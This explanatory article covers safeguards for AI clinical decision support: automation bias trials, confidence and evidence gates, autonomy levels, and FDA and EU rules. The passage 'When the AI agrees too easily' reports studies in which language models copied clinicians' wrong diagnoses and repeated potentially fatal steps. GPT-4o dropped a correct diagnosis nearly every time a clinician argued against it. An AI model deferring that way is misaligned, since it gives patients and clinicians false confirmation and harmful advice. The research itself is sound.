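Automation bias is hard to measure in a clinic because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong, so researchers insert errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

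The physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases averaged about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. The physicians given flawed advice scored lower even though they had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the AI.

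Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

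Clinicians also follow bad advice in real care. The figure Chen and colleagues cite, 67 of 115 harmful recommendations reaching the final record, comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The study covered the first version of AI Consult, the one with the button, between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), which they classed as major concerns in 37 cases and minor in 78. The clinician had adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42.

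Clinicians therefore followed 58% of the harmful advice, whereas Agweyu and colleagues report that they followed 22% of the beneficial advice. When the researchers later checked the cases with major concerns, they found that most involved an omission by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" advice like that by doing nothing, while good advice usually requires a change of plan, so the difference does not show that clinicians prefer bad advice.

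The follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm as a result. Many of the major concerns were judgement calls, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool did more good than harm.

### When the AI agrees too easily

An AI fails as a second opinion if it endorses a clinician's wrong treatment, and it may do so because it has seen the clinician's opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first analysed a case alone, then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

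When an expert's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying. The proportion of runs in which the model's and expert's lists shared at least three diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

When the clinician's list was misleading and lacked the correct diagnosis, the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. The misleading input also contained harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

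The models also responded differently to clinicians' arguments. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for it, but also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6% to 7% of cases, but accepted a valid correction in only about 27%. If GPT-4o was given the clinician's opinion, its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the clinician is right. A clinician who finds a mistake may struggle to get those versions of GPT-5 to correct it.

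Agreement between the clinician and the AI is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right if the clinician sometimes copies the AI's advice. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the clinician and the AI would each be right 80% of the time, independently of each other.

| How often the AI copies the clinician | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
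| Half the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

As the AI copies the clinician's judgment more often, the clinician sees more agreement, but that agreement is weaker evidence that the judgment is right. If the AI always copies, the clinician is no more likely to be right than without the AI.

AI Consult used GPT-4o and read the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it, so a green tick was not independent confirmation. The effect may have been smaller there than in these experiments, because the model was instructed to look for errors and often flagged them.

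Lopez and colleagues found that, in three models, adding a sentence expressing the clinician's doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", restored the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input without removing the benefit of expert input. This and two similar prompts also cut the repetition of steps with mild or moderate potential for harm by more than 60% on average. However, GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

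### Telling the AI that it is wrong

Clinicians also influence an AI deliberately, by rejecting its advice. Chen and colleagues, who also audited the decisions on the way to a diagnosis, tested whether such feedback makes the next decisions safer. They took 150 cases at the point of a system's first error and let the same system continue from there with different feedback. In one version, the system was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, it was told what the problem was, what the correct action was and why. People with clinical backgrounds then rated the next decisions without knowing which feedback the system had received.

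| Result | Bare rejection | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and the next decision defensible, with no potentially unsafe element | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The content of the correction mattered, but its format did not. The same information in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

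The last row is more worrying because only 39.6% of specific corrections led to a full recovery, in which the error was gone, the decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem followed within two checkpoints. The corrections were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on them after the evidence had changed. For example, if a doctor tells the system to give a blood thinner for a suspected clot and the next day's tests suggest internal bleeding, a system that keeps following the correction may continue the drug.

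This probably explains only part of the difference. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a specific correction and 13% after a bare rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, these claims would account for about 4 of the 10 extra cases per 100. The difference between 30.2% and 19.7% is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 19 points.

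Specific correction is still clearly better than rejection alone, which left the original error in place about three times out of four. But a clinician who has corrected the AI needs to check its next recommendations at least as carefully as before.

### What a confirmation step needs

If a system records only a click on "accept", its records don't show whether the clinician considered the decision or clicked out of habit. For confirmation to be meaningful, the clinician needs to form an independent view before seeing the recommendation, see the evidence, have enough time and record a reason.

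Lopez and colleagues suggest asking the AI for its diagnoses before telling it the clinician's, so that it can't copy them. But a clinician who reads the AI's list first may defer to it too readily, which is known as automation bias. A record system could avoid both problems by having the clinician enter a provisional diagnosis while the AI works from the symptoms and test results alone, and then showing the two side by side. Urgent warnings should appear without waiting for the clinician's entry.

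The clinician must be able to check the evidence, such as the test result behind a recommendation or a note that the result is missing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A written or visual explanation is not always enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, which was not a significant improvement.

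A warning about the particular case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the rating together, so it can't show which one helped. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

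Checking takes time that a busy clinic may not have. Spending two minutes on a red alert would use almost a fifth of the median 11-minute visit in the Kenyan trial. With red alerts in 35% to 45% of visits, the average would be 42 to 54 seconds per patient. The alert also has to arrive before the clinician acts. Some of Penda's clinicians used to write their notes after the patient went to collect medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

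Recording why a clinician disagreed with the advice would make it possible to learn from the disagreement. As Korom and colleagues point out, an unresolved red alert can mean that the clinician didn't see it, didn't read it or decided against it. A short note, such as "already tried this drug, no effect", would show a reviewer which it was and give the AI a specific correction. The system should also store the reason with the evidence available at the time and prompt the clinician to look again when new results arrive.

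If the system prompted clinicians for a reason every time, they would soon enter the same stock phrase in every record, so it makes sense to limit the prompt to serious alerts. But if it prompts only clinicians who reject its advice, accepting becomes the quicker option. It should therefore also prompt clinicians who abandon their own first view in favour of the AI's.

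## Combining the three conditions into one rule

A recommendation can meet the evidence condition but not the risk condition, or the reverse, so a system needs a rule that covers every combination. The table gives a simple one. Evidence is "sufficient" if it is enough to support the conclusion the AI proposes, and confirmation is "present" if a clinician has accepted this recommendation for this patient.

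| Evidence | Risk | Confirmation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Low | Present | Provide |
| Sufficient | Low | Absent | Provide, marked as unconfirmed |
| Sufficient | High | Present | Provide |
| Sufficient | High | Absent | Limit to a draft that stays locked until a clinician signs it |
| Insufficient | Low | Present | Limit to a list of possible diagnoses |
| Insufficient | Low | Absent | Limit to general information or a request for the missing fact |
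| Insufficient | High | Present | Limit to a referral or a request for the missing test |
| Insufficient | High | Absent | Limit to an urgent referral if the evidence supports one; otherwise withhold |

The case of the 58-year-old man with chest pain falls in the last row until his doctor has reviewed it, so he gets the urgent referral.

In the lower half of the table, the system never gives the full recommendation, even if the doctor confirms, because confirmation doesn't supply missing evidence such as a troponin result. If the doctor knows the missing fact, they can enter it, and the case moves to the upper half. The doctor can still act without the system's recommendation.

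A hospital can make the rule stricter. For example, Guardrailed AMIE, a Google chatbot that can ask patients questions but can't give them medical advice, needs a physician's approval for every case, so the outcome in its second row would also be a locked draft.

### Forms of limited advice

The limited outputs carry different dangers, and the best choice depends on who will read them.

| Form | Example | What can go wrong |
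|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses without a choice | "Heart attack, clot in the lung, strained muscle" | The reader takes the first item as the answer |
| Request for the missing test | "Measure troponin" | The patient waits for a test that the clinic can't do quickly |
| General information | "Chest pain can come from the heart, lungs or muscles" | A worried patient finds false reassurance in it |
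| Referral | "Go to the emergency department now" | Healthy people fill the queue |
| Draft locked until signed | A prescription that the pharmacy can't see yet | The doctor signs without reading |

A system can also produce limited advice by removing the part of an answer that fails a check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an example about apixaban, a blood thinner for people with atrial fibrillation. The system splits its answer into 12 claims and checks each against guidelines and the official drug label. Three guidelines support apixaban, but the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's range fails, because the patient's value is 22 mL per minute and the label's minimum for standard dosing is 25. The gate blocks the full answer and releases a shorter one, in which apixaban is a supported choice but this patient needs a lower dose or another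 drug.

This is more useful to the doctor than an abstention. But the advice to lower the dose is also a recommendation, so the gate would have to check it. Deleting a claim is safe only if the remaining text still makes sense.

### The order of the tests

If a case has to pass every test, the order of the tests doesn't change which cases get through. It does change how much computing and clinician time the tests take, and which reason the doctor reads when a case is stopped. Qiu and colleagues run their tests in order of how much computing they need, with full review by clinicians as the last resort. Clinicians' time is usually the scarcest resource, so it makes sense to ask for confirmation last.

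The order also affects the result when one test sets the standard for another. Under Chow's rule, the confidence a case needs depends on how much harm an error would do, so the system has to assess the risk before judging whether the confidence is high enough. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other systems' medical output, starts with risk for the same reason. It assigns each application to one of three risk tiers, and the tier determines all later requirements.

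A tier for the whole application can't account for an unusual patient, though. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* therefore proposes that a hospital give each task a starting tier, then raise the level of review if a case carries a risk of severe or irreversible harm, is urgent, or contains conflicting information. For example, a medication review might normally need a quick check but require a full one if the patient takes a drug for which a small dosing error can be fatal.

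A patient-facing system could check warning signs, scope, risk, evidence and confirmation, in that order. Warning signs come first because advice to call an ambulance shouldn't wait for the other checks. Scope comes second because a confidence value means little for patients the system wasn't built for.

### Vetoes and weighted scores

A veto stops a case regardless of its other merits. A weighted score lets a high value for one quality make up for a low value for another. That would be dangerous for a patient with a penicillin allergy, because even high confidence in the diagnosis doesn't make penicillin safe for them. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026), which concerns computer models of individual patients, separates hard violations from graded criteria. Under its rules, a language model's favourable judgement can't override a valid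 mandatory contradiction.

Weighting can also dilute a contradiction. In the apixaban example, the false claim made up 8% of the answer by weight, above the 5% limit. If the answer had been twice as long, the same claim would have made up about 4%, and a rule based only on this share would have allowed the answer.

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested a weighted score at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Their models predicted, among other things, whether intensive care patients would stay longer than 72 hours. The score combined the model's confidence in its prediction (*C*), the quality of its explanation (*E*) and its agreement with guidelines (*S*), each between 0 and 1. The system released a prediction if

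0.60*C* + 0.44*E* + 0.16*S* ≥ 0.70.

A confidence of 0.95 and an explanation score (*E*) of 0.4 already bring the total to 0.75, so a prediction could pass even if its agreement with guidelines (*S*) were zero. This didn't happen in the study because *S* was close to 0.67 for nearly every patient. *E* hardly varied either, so the rule made the same decision as confidence alone in 99.4% of 1,000 cases. When the researchers fitted the weights to real outcomes, confidence received all the weight.

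The score therefore functioned as a single check, although it appeared to combine three. The explanation score was also unrelated to how useful physicians found the explanations, but this may be because the explanations contained errors and not because the score was flawed. Yu and colleagues conclude that a hospital should use transparency to decide how many errors to tolerate from a system, and confidence to decide about individual cases.

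Vetoes have their own drawback, because their errors accumulate. If five vetoes each wrongly stop 5% of sound recommendations, independently of one another, together they stop 23%. A designer should probably reserve vetoes for facts that nothing can outweigh, such as an allergy, and use a score where qualities can compensate for each other, as when several weak signs together suggest an infection.

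### When a gate breaks down

A gate is software, so it can crash, time out or receive data it can't read. The system then has to either *fail open*, releasing the recommendation unchecked, or *fail closed*, withholding it. For most advice it should fail closed and tell the doctor that the gate isn't working. It shouldn't report "insufficient evidence", because the doctor would then look for a missing fact about the patient.

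Urgent warnings, by contrast, should appear even when every other part of the system is down. One example is a fixed message telling anyone with new chest pain to call the emergency number.

Silent breakdowns are harder to handle. If the man with chest pain had a normal troponin result from a visit last week, a simple input check would pass the case because the field is filled, even though the old result is not evidence about this morning's pain. Each result therefore needs an expiry time.

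Settings can also disable a gate without any error message. The rule that Yu and colleagues tested includes a penalty for poor explanations, normally set at 0.20. When they raised it to 0.40, no prediction passed in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, however accurate the model was. A setting can also let more predictions through without anyone deciding to trust the model more. When they changed only which patients' data the program used to fill in missing values, one model's explanation score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 and the share of predictions released rose from 52% to 60%.

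### Liu's five levels of autonomy

How much the gates matter depends partly on what the AI is allowed to do. The scale that Liu and Liu published in November 2026 runs from A0 to A4. The examples below are hypothetical and concern a bladder infection.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the guideline on bladder infections |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a particular antibiotic |
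| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the prescription and sends it once the doctor authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription itself if the patient meets set conditions |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows the patient and changes the drug if symptoms persist |

Two boundaries matter most. The *action-enablement boundary*, between A1 and A2, is where the system starts preparing actions it can carry out. At A1, the patient gets no prescription unless the doctor writes the drug and dose, whereas at A2 the doctor only has to click once. Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. Approving 40 prescriptions at once from a list would hardly qualify.

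The *delegation boundary*, between A2 and A3, is where the system begins to act without approval for the individual case. Beyond it, the confirmation column of the decision table no longer applies, so the evidence and risk tests have to stop every error that a clinician would have caught. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing them. It recommends putting human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, because a nominal review at the end is less effective.

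Other classifications put their main dividing line near the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls its Level 3 the critical transition from advice to delegated execution. A draft law in Utah separates systems that take no clinical action without a provider's decision from those that act before a provider reviews the case, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

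Each level applies to a specific task and action within a specific workflow, so one product can have several levels. Nolla's acne system in Utah appears to be at A2 for the first 100 patients, whose prescriptions a physician approves in advance, and at A3 afterwards. The software may be the same at both levels. If the conditions for A3 are not met, the hospital can downgrade the task to A2, provided it has enough clinicians to take over the approvals.

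Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, add a condition for systems that move instruments or patients. However competent the system, its authority should depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or treat its effects, and keep the damage within limits. The same idea is useful for prescriptions, because a patient can stop using an unsuitable acne cream but can't undo a dose of a clot-dissolving drug that has already caused a bleed.

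Both proposals are conceptual. Liu and Liu say that independent studies still need to test whether different people would assign a system the same level and whether the controls improve care.

### R-GCRED, a gate for depression screening

Saidi and Almulla (2026), in *R-GCRED*, built a system that combines a test of evidence with a weighting of errors. It reads interviews or social media posts and recommends routine monitoring or follow-up screening for depression. It works in five steps:

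1. **Find symptoms.** For each piece of text, the system looks up the most relevant entries in a fixed list of depressive symptoms. GPT-4.1 then marks whether the text supports or contradicts each one and quotes the passage.
2. **Check the quotations.** The system discards any symptom that the quoted text doesn't support.
3. **Estimate the risk.** A small neural network turns the remaining evidence into a probability of depression and a severity score. The system then adjusts the probability to improve its calibration.
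4. **Abstain if in doubt.** The network repeats its estimate 30 times with random parts switched off. If the variance of the results exceeds 0.025, or the measure of evidence coverage is below 0.30, the system reports insufficient evidence and asks for more.
5. **Weigh the errors.** A missed case costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1, so the system recommends screening if the probability of depression exceeds 1/(1 + 2), or 33%.

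The uncertainty limit is looser than it looks, because a variance of 0.025 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If half of the 30 estimates were 20% and the other half 50%, the variance would be 0.0225, and the system would accept the case. It would then recommend screening because the average, 35%, is above the 33% threshold, even though half of the estimates are well below it.

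Saidi and Almulla tested the system on transcripts of 189 interviews and posts by 909 Reddit users. On the interviews, it detected 82% of the people whose questionnaire scores indicated depression, compared with 78% for the best competing model. It abstained in 8.7% of cases, recommended monitoring in 68.4% and recommended follow-up screening in 22.9%.

The article doesn't say which group these three percentages describe. If they describe the Reddit users, the system recommended screening for about 208 people, but only 102 of the 909 belonged to the depression group. At least half of the recommendations would then have been unnecessary, which may be acceptable for a questionnaire that takes a few minutes.

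Saidi and Almulla don't report accuracy separately for accepted and abstained cases, so readers can't tell whether the system abstained on the cases it would have got wrong. The headings of three results tables also begin with "Expected", and it is unclear whether their figures are measurements or projections. One of these tables reports that the quotation check cuts unsupported symptoms from 7.6% to 1.9%.

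The risk condition uses the same 2 to 1 ratio for everyone, even if one person is in much greater danger than another. The ratio is an experimental setting that Saidi and Almulla did not derive from clinical costs. The symptoms they list don't include suicidal thoughts, so a real service would need a separate rule for those. The design leaves the final decision to a clinician, but nobody tested that step.

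### The Clinical Harness proposal

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control layer for hospitals that use several AI tools on the same patient. Each tool, called a skill, has a card that records its purpose, limits, the evidence for it and what should happen when it fails. The paper's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, with nine skills ranging from patient education to planning surgery.

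A request to use a skill passes through five checks:

1. Are the inputs complete, in the right format and from a known source?
2. Does the request break a hard clinical rule, such as a drug allergy?
3. Is the confidence high enough?
4. Is the request within the skill's registered scope?
5. Does a clinician have to confirm it?

A failure at any point stops the request, sends it for review where appropriate and leaves a record. Checking scope before confidence would usually save work without changing which requests get through.

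Suppose a patient has a routine CT scan for a reason unrelated to bone health. One skill estimates bone density from the images, but withholds its result if the image quality is poor or the scanner settings are outside the range in which it was validated. A low-risk patient may receive general education about bone health. For a high-risk patient, other skills assess the diagnosis and fracture risk, and another suggests a class of drug after checking allergies and kidney function. That last skill can't place an order, and a clinician has to confirm, change or reject the plan.

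The proposal deals with failures that a single gate would miss. Two skills may each be accurate but assume different patient groups or units, so a sequence of correct outputs can still produce an unsafe plan. If skills give conflicting results, the system must reconcile them or ask a clinician, and may not quietly average them. The hospital also decides in advance how long a result stays valid and what happens if a skill doesn't return one in time.

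Xu and colleagues tested none of this, produced no data or code, and describe the nine skills as a specification. They propose validating each skill first, then running the whole system in the background without showing its advice to anyone. The proposal is a good list of what can go wrong between components, but it does not show how often the checks would stop a harmful recommendation.

### One thousand patients

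Neither design has results for the whole path, so this example uses 1,000 invented patients to show what such results would look like. Without gates, the AI is wrong in 150 cases, an accuracy of 85%. An evidence gate withholds 200 recommendations, 90 of which are wrong. Of the remaining 800, the system sends 150 high-risk cases to clinicians for confirmation and releases the other 650.

| Route | Cases | AI's errors | Errors after any clinician review |
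|---|---|---|---|
| Released without confirmation | 650 | 40 | 40 |
| High risk, sent for confirmation | 150 | 20 | 21 |
| Withheld, decided by a clinician | 200 | 90 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 101 |

Of the 650 released recommendations, 610 are right, so a company could truthfully advertise 93.8% accuracy. The whole path is right for 899 of the 1,000 patients, or 89.9%.

The confirmation step raises the number of errors from 20 to 21, because clinicians correct 12 of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overturn 13 of its right answers. The step may still be worthwhile if the 12 were missed heart attacks and the 13 led only to an extra night in hospital, but not if the clinicians sent home 13 patients whom the AI had correctly recommended admitting.

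Most of the benefit comes from the withheld cases, so it depends on how accurately clinicians decide them. If clinicians err in 80 of the 200 withheld cases instead of 40, total errors rise to 141 and the path's accuracy falls to 85.9%. The hospital would then have reviewed 350 cases to avoid nine errors, although the released recommendations would still be 93.8% accurate.

In the Mayo Clinic study of 1,000 intensive care cases, the model made 222 errors. The gate released 765 predictions, 141 of them wrong, and deferred 235, 81 of them wrong. Assuming that clinicians correct 80% of the deferred errors, Yu and colleagues calculate that 157 errors would remain, compared with about 180 if the system had deferred the same number of cases at random.

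The figures for the invented gate are therefore rather optimistic. It stops 60% of the AI's errors by withholding a fifth of the cases, while the real gate stopped 36% by deferring nearly a quarter. The calculation by Yu and colleagues is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers never overturn a right answer. If they overturned the model's answer in 10% of the 154 deferred cases that it had right, about 173 errors would remain.

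### Enough time for review

Suppose a clinician needs ten minutes for a withheld case and four for a confirmation. The 350 reviews in the invented group then take about 43 hours. If the clinic has only 30 hours and does the confirmations first, it has six minutes left for each withheld case. The evidence is weakest in those cases, so rushing them could easily produce the 80 errors that cancel most of the gate's benefit.

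A stricter gate would release fewer errors, but it would also give clinicians more cases and less time for each. If a gate fails closed and sends all 1,000 cases to clinicians at ten minutes each, it creates about 167 hours of work. A hospital should therefore choose the threshold and staffing together, and decide in advance which cases clinicians will review first.

Another hospital's workload is a poor guide to a hospital's own. In Yu and colleagues' tests on one hospital's patients, the share of deferred cases ranged from 11% to 63% under the same default settings, depending on the model and on whether it predicted death or a long stay. They also tried a threshold certified to keep errors among released predictions at or below 20%. For their main long-stay model, this threshold released only 15% of predictions on average, which would leave the other 85% to clinicians.

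The certified threshold did much better for mortality predictions, releasing 86% to 97% of them under a 10% error limit. But only about one patient in ten died, so a program that always predicted survival would have had an error rate close to that limit.

Some of the extra work is avoidable. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a proposed gate for chatbots that answer patients directly, scores each answer for clinical risk and for invented content. Its developers acknowledge that it may refer harmless questions to health professionals. These referrals take time away from patients who need it more.

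### Errors that pass every gate

Three checks look much safer than one if their failures are independent. Suppose all 1,000 cases went through three checks, and each check missed 30 of the AI's 150 errors, or 20%. If the misses were independent, only 0.8% of the errors, or about one, would get past all three.

Now suppose that 15 of the 150 errors arise because the laboratory filed another patient's troponin result in the record. These cases pass the evidence gate because the record is complete and the risk gate because the result is normal, and the clinician reads the same number. Each check could still miss 30 errors in total, so its miss rate would not change, but at least 15 errors would now get past all three.

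The gates can also fail together because one of them controls another. If the risk gate labels a dangerous case as low risk, the system skips the confirmation step and the clinician cannot catch the mistake. The risk gate's sensitivity therefore limits how many errors confirmation can catch, however careful the clinicians are.

In the Mayo Clinic study, 141 of the 222 errors, or 64%, passed the gate because the model's confidence was high. In one case, the model gave a 78% probability that a 77-year-old with normal vital signs and kidney function would leave intensive care within 72 hours, but the patient stayed longer. The scores for explanation and guideline agreement didn't identify such cases, so adding them to the rule gave no extra protection.

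A further check helps most if it uses information that the others lack. For the laboratory mix-up, that could be a second blood sample. Developers can measure how much the gates' misses overlap by giving all the gates the same set of known errors and counting how many errors get past every gate. Multiplying the separate miss rates would give far too low a figure whenever the gates share a weakness.

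## Who sets the conditions, and how they are checked after launch

At least five parties influence what the family doctor reads about the 58-year-old man with chest pain.

| Party | What it typically decides | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Professional body | The standard of care that the rules follow | Low risk means a chance below 1% of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days |
| Developer | Required facts, confidence calculation, default threshold | Troponin is mandatory |
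| Regulator | Whether the product needs authorisation, and on what evidence | Whether the adviser is a medical device |
| Hospital or clinic | Which patients to use it for, local threshold, staffing | Who takes over when the system withholds advice |
| Clinician | Whether to follow the advice for this patient | Whether to call an ambulance |

One party can undo another's work, as when a developer tests a strict threshold and a hospital then relaxes it because its clinicians can't keep up with the deferred cases. In guidance on its website, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, therefore tells hospitals to decide which executive is accountable before they introduce AI.

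### Software that American law exempts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

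1. It doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

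The fourth criterion resembles clinician confirmation, but it concerns what the software lets a clinician do, so an exempt product doesn't become a device just because a doctor accepts every suggestion within two seconds.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria, but it is guidance and doesn't legally bind companies. For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling name the required inputs and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant patient facts and what remains unknown. An adviser that follows this recommendation would show the doctor that the troponin result is missing. But the four criteria don't require it to withhold "low risk" for that reason, meet an accuracy target or count its needless abstentions.

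### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options as a device. Under the 2026 guidance, such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The exemption therefore depends on a policy that the agency could withdraw. The National Law Review reports that the FDA introduced the policy without asking for public comment.

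This affects any gate that shows a list when confidence is low and a single answer when it is high. One of the FDA's examples is software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The agency gives no percentage, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate" either. Suppose a system estimates a 97% chance that a lingering cough is a viral infection and a 3% chance that it is lung cancer. A developer might call 3% highly improbable, but many doctors would still want an X-ray. Unless the FDA objects, the developer's threshold determines whether the system shows one diagnosis or both.

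The agency is stricter about urgent decisions. It used to consider them under the third criterion and now does so under the fourth, because a hurried clinician has too little time to weigh other information and is more prone to automation bias. Faruq and Deoras give pairs of similar products that the agency treats differently.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA would regulate as a device | Difference |
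|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Assigns patients with chronic back pain to one care pathway | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
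| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself | Type of data |

The antibiotic system by Gárate and colleagues would probably fall in the left column for a routine infection, but perhaps not for suspected sepsis. The chest pain adviser is easier to classify. Another of the FDA's examples, which the agency considers a device, is software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to find patients who may be having a heart attack.

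Stricter rules for urgent advice make sense because errors do the most harm there, but they also give developers a reason to leave emergencies out of an otherwise exempt product. The system would then not advise the family doctor to send the man to hospital, which is the most useful advice it could release. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a company that sold the same system to the public wouldn't qualify.

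Exempt software receives little national oversight. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) observes that no national policy guides how companies develop AI that isn't a medical device or how hospitals adopt it.

### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions on subjects such as risk, monitoring after launch, AI that acts by itself, and testing a product's competency before it goes on sale. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October.

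In the paper's scheme, as the law firm Covington (2026) summarises it, risk rises as the software directs the user more strongly or acts more independently, and as the consequences of a wrong output become more serious. A gate can reduce the first source of risk by replacing an instruction with a list of options, but it can't make the consequences of an error, such as a missed heart attack, less serious.

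In September 2025, the FDA asked for ideas on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq (2025). It did not announce new requirements at that stage.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to:

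- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the advice can take a product out of device regulation, whereas in the EU, oversight is an additional duty for products already regulated.

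Article 14 requires that a clinician can intervene, but it doesn't require one to approve each recommendation. A hospital could therefore let a gate release low-risk advice without confirmation, provided that staff can override it. By contrast, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act doesn't set a confidence threshold or a limit on needless abstentions.

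Being aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, as the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests.

Other articles of the Act require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Organisations using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

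None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage tool that is also a device could fall into both categories, so its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

### Guidance for hospitals

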